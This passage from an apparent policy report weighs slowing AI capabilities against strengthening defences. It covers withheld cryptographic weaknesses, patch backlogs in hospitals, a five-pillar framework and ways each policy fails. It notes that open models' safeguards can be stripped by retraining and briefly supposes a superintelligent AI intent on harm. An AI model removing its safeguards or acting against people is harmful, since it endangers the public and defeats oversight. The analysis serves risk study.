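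| | Replacement takes seven months | Replacement takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| Methods published in part (5% a month) | 30% | 91% |
| Methods withheld (2.5% a month) | 16% | 70% |

Withholding the methods nearly halves the danger for the fast organisation but cuts it by less than a quarter for the slow one. With these figures, replacing the cryptography quickly helps more than secrecy, and doing both helps most. The true monthly chance could be far higher or lower. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that others could too. However, the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

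Moving to new cryptography faster cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warned that they are collecting encrypted information now to decipher later. If a spy copied a diplomat's message in 2025, new cryptography in 2027 will not make that copy any safer. The only protection left is to keep the spy from learning how to decrypt it for as long as its contents matter.

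Publicity also has a drawback, because it tells attackers that there is something to find. But thousands of organisations would be unlikely to replace their cryptography quickly without being told why. As a compromise, the companies announced that weaknesses existed but did not name the algorithms. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

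The replacement cryptography may also have flaws. Shortly before the December announcement, Anthropic had published separate research that lowered its long-term confidence in some of the mathematics behind newer cryptography, though the results had no practical consequences for systems in use. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness should be measured by agility, the ability to change algorithms easily, rather than by faith in any one algorithm. An agile organisation is less vulnerable when someone finds a new weakness.

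### Finding software flaws and repairing them

Ordinary software flaws are easier to fix than cryptographic standards, but there are far more of them. If AI finds flaws faster than people repair them, attackers gain. There is much better evidence from 2026 about attack than about repair.

Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws, which attackers can exploit against anyone who has not yet installed the updates that fix them. The rise from 33.3% to 81% between one model and the next therefore suggests that delaying updates is becoming more dangerous. NIST scored K3 itself at 32% on a different test of writing attacks, higher than the model that had been the most capable open one in June 2026.

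AI may help much more with writing fixes for software flaws than with installing them. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. This is encouraging for software makers, but a hospital still has to test each update, find a time when it can switch off the affected machines, and check that everything works afterwards.

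Suppose AI finds 100 flaws a month in a hospital's software and the staff can install only 60 fixes a month. After six months, 240 known flaws remain. This backlog is less alarming if the staff fix the worst flaws first and attackers know about only a few of the rest. It is more alarming if everyone has the same model, because attackers will then tend to find the same flaws. Programmers and AI systems add new flaws whenever they write new code, so defenders can't count on catching up because the supply runs out.

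The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has reviewed software vulnerabilities from fiscal years 2024 and 2025 to set a baseline before AI is more widely used to find such flaws, according to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*. Investigators will need later figures on both discovery and repair to tell whether attackers or defenders are gaining. AI is clearly improving fast at attacking known flaws, but it is still uncertain whether defenders are falling behind overall.

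### The federation's five pillars

The Federation of American Scientists recommends working on every factor of the TVC formula at once. It groups its policies into five pillars, which depend on government expertise and coordination.

| Pillar | Effect on threat | Effect on vulnerability | Effect on consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and early warning | Detects dangerous capabilities before many people can misuse them | Gives defenders time to strengthen weak points | Lets other measures start before harm spreads |
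| Controls on models, computing power and access | Keep dangerous capabilities from attackers | Keep insecure models out of important systems | Rule out some of the worst kinds of misuse |
| Rules for how institutions use AI | Prevent some accidents that need no attacker | Reduce unchecked reliance on AI | Preserve time to think before acting |
| Helping defence advance faster than attack | Raises attackers' costs and delays their access | Repairs systems before attackers have the same tools | Slows the spread of harm |
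| Resilience | Makes some attacks less rewarding | Adds backups and spare capacity | Reduces casualties and speeds recovery |

Every pillar affects all three factors, but controls on models mostly affect threat and vulnerability, while resilience mostly affects consequence. The federation wants several layers of defence because each will have gaps, and serious harm happens when a threat can pass through the gaps in all of them.

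The fourth pillar comes closest to creating an adaptation buffer on purpose. A developer would release a model with strong hacking skills first to trusted defenders, such as the operators of power grids, and only later to everyone else. This keeps the threat lower while the defenders fix their weaknesses. The delay also holds up beneficial uses, so the federation asks for clear rules on who counts as a defender and regular reviews of whether each restriction should end.

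Early warning helps only if someone acts on it. The federation cautions that measurement can otherwise become "dashboard theater". For example, an accurate report that a model can now attack hospitals does not protect a hospital that has no money to respond.

### Where each policy could fail

Preparation helps least against AI that is far more capable than the people defending themselves. Nobody can build a defence against a method that nobody has imagined, and some vulnerabilities, such as people's need for air, cannot be fixed. Against a superintelligent system that wanted to harm people, limiting the threat might be the only policy with much chance of working. This is also why Lifland wants a delay of years rather than months. Researchers do not yet know how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe, whereas they do know how to replace a cryptographic algorithm.

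Even a known defence can cost too much. Suppose a gang spends $100,000 on an AI-designed attack that works against 5,000 hospitals, and each hospital would have to spend $200,000 to stop it. Together, the hospitals would have to spend $1 billion before anything had gone wrong. Defence costs much less when a software maker can fix the flaw once for everybody, which is a good reason to give such companies early access to powerful models.

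Limits on AI can fail. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't recall it, and the federation warns that users can remove its safeguards or retrain it for harmful purposes. The AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking skills of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Companies can also drop limits they set for themselves. Anthropic, for example, describes its 14-day wait as an experiment and could end it at any time. A law would be harder to drop, but it would bind only the companies it covers.

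An imperfect limit can still be useful. If restrictions delayed the spread of a capability by three months, defenders with a six-month buffer would have nine months instead. But they benefit only if they use the extra time. If hospitals put off repairs because attackers have no access to the best models, they will be just as vulnerable when the limit fails, and may have less warning. The institute similarly warned that the gap between open and closed models should not lead to complacency.

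Preparation can encourage recklessness. A developer might release a dangerous model early, keep the profits, and argue that hospitals should have protected themselves at their own expense. The federation insists that resilience must not become an excuse for tolerating hazards that were preventable at the source.

Deaths from severe cyclones in Bangladesh fell steeply as protection improved. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a company might well release a stronger model if it believed that society could cope, whereas building shelters does not make cyclones stronger. Making developers pay for some of the damage or defences would give them a reason to be more careful, but it would work less well for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

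### Evidence that would favour one policy over the other

For misuse, the most useful comparison is between the time attackers take to acquire a capability (the buffer) and the time defenders take to repair the systems it threatens. Researchers could record what share of hospitals had installed an important fix after 30, 90 and 180 days. If nearly all had done so well within the buffer, the case for relying on adaptation would be strong. If repairs still took years while the buffer shrank to three or four months, governments would have more reason to limit access to the most advanced models or slow their development.

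Anyone has been able to download K3.1 Pro since November 2026, so its release provides a test. If serious attacks on known flaws do not become more common over the next year or two, either defences are better than the model's score suggests or attackers lack something other than skill, such as organisation or motive. A steep rise in attacks would support tighter limits on future open models, though investigators would have to check that attackers had used open models rather than closed ones.

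Supporters of limits also need evidence that the limits hold. They could ask independent teams to retrain a model like K3.1 Pro and measure how much time and money it takes to restore the missing skills. If a week and a few thousand dollars were enough, removing the training data would have achieved little. If restoring them took months and scarce expertise, removing the data would be a worthwhile way to lengthen the buffer, provided that attackers could not switch to another model.

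Anthropic and OpenAI are due to finish replacing weak cryptography by the middle of 2027, and whether they do will be evidence of how practical it is to reduce vulnerability. Both have money, expert staff and detailed knowledge of the danger. If they miss a deadline they chose themselves, a small hospital or a town council is unlikely to do better.
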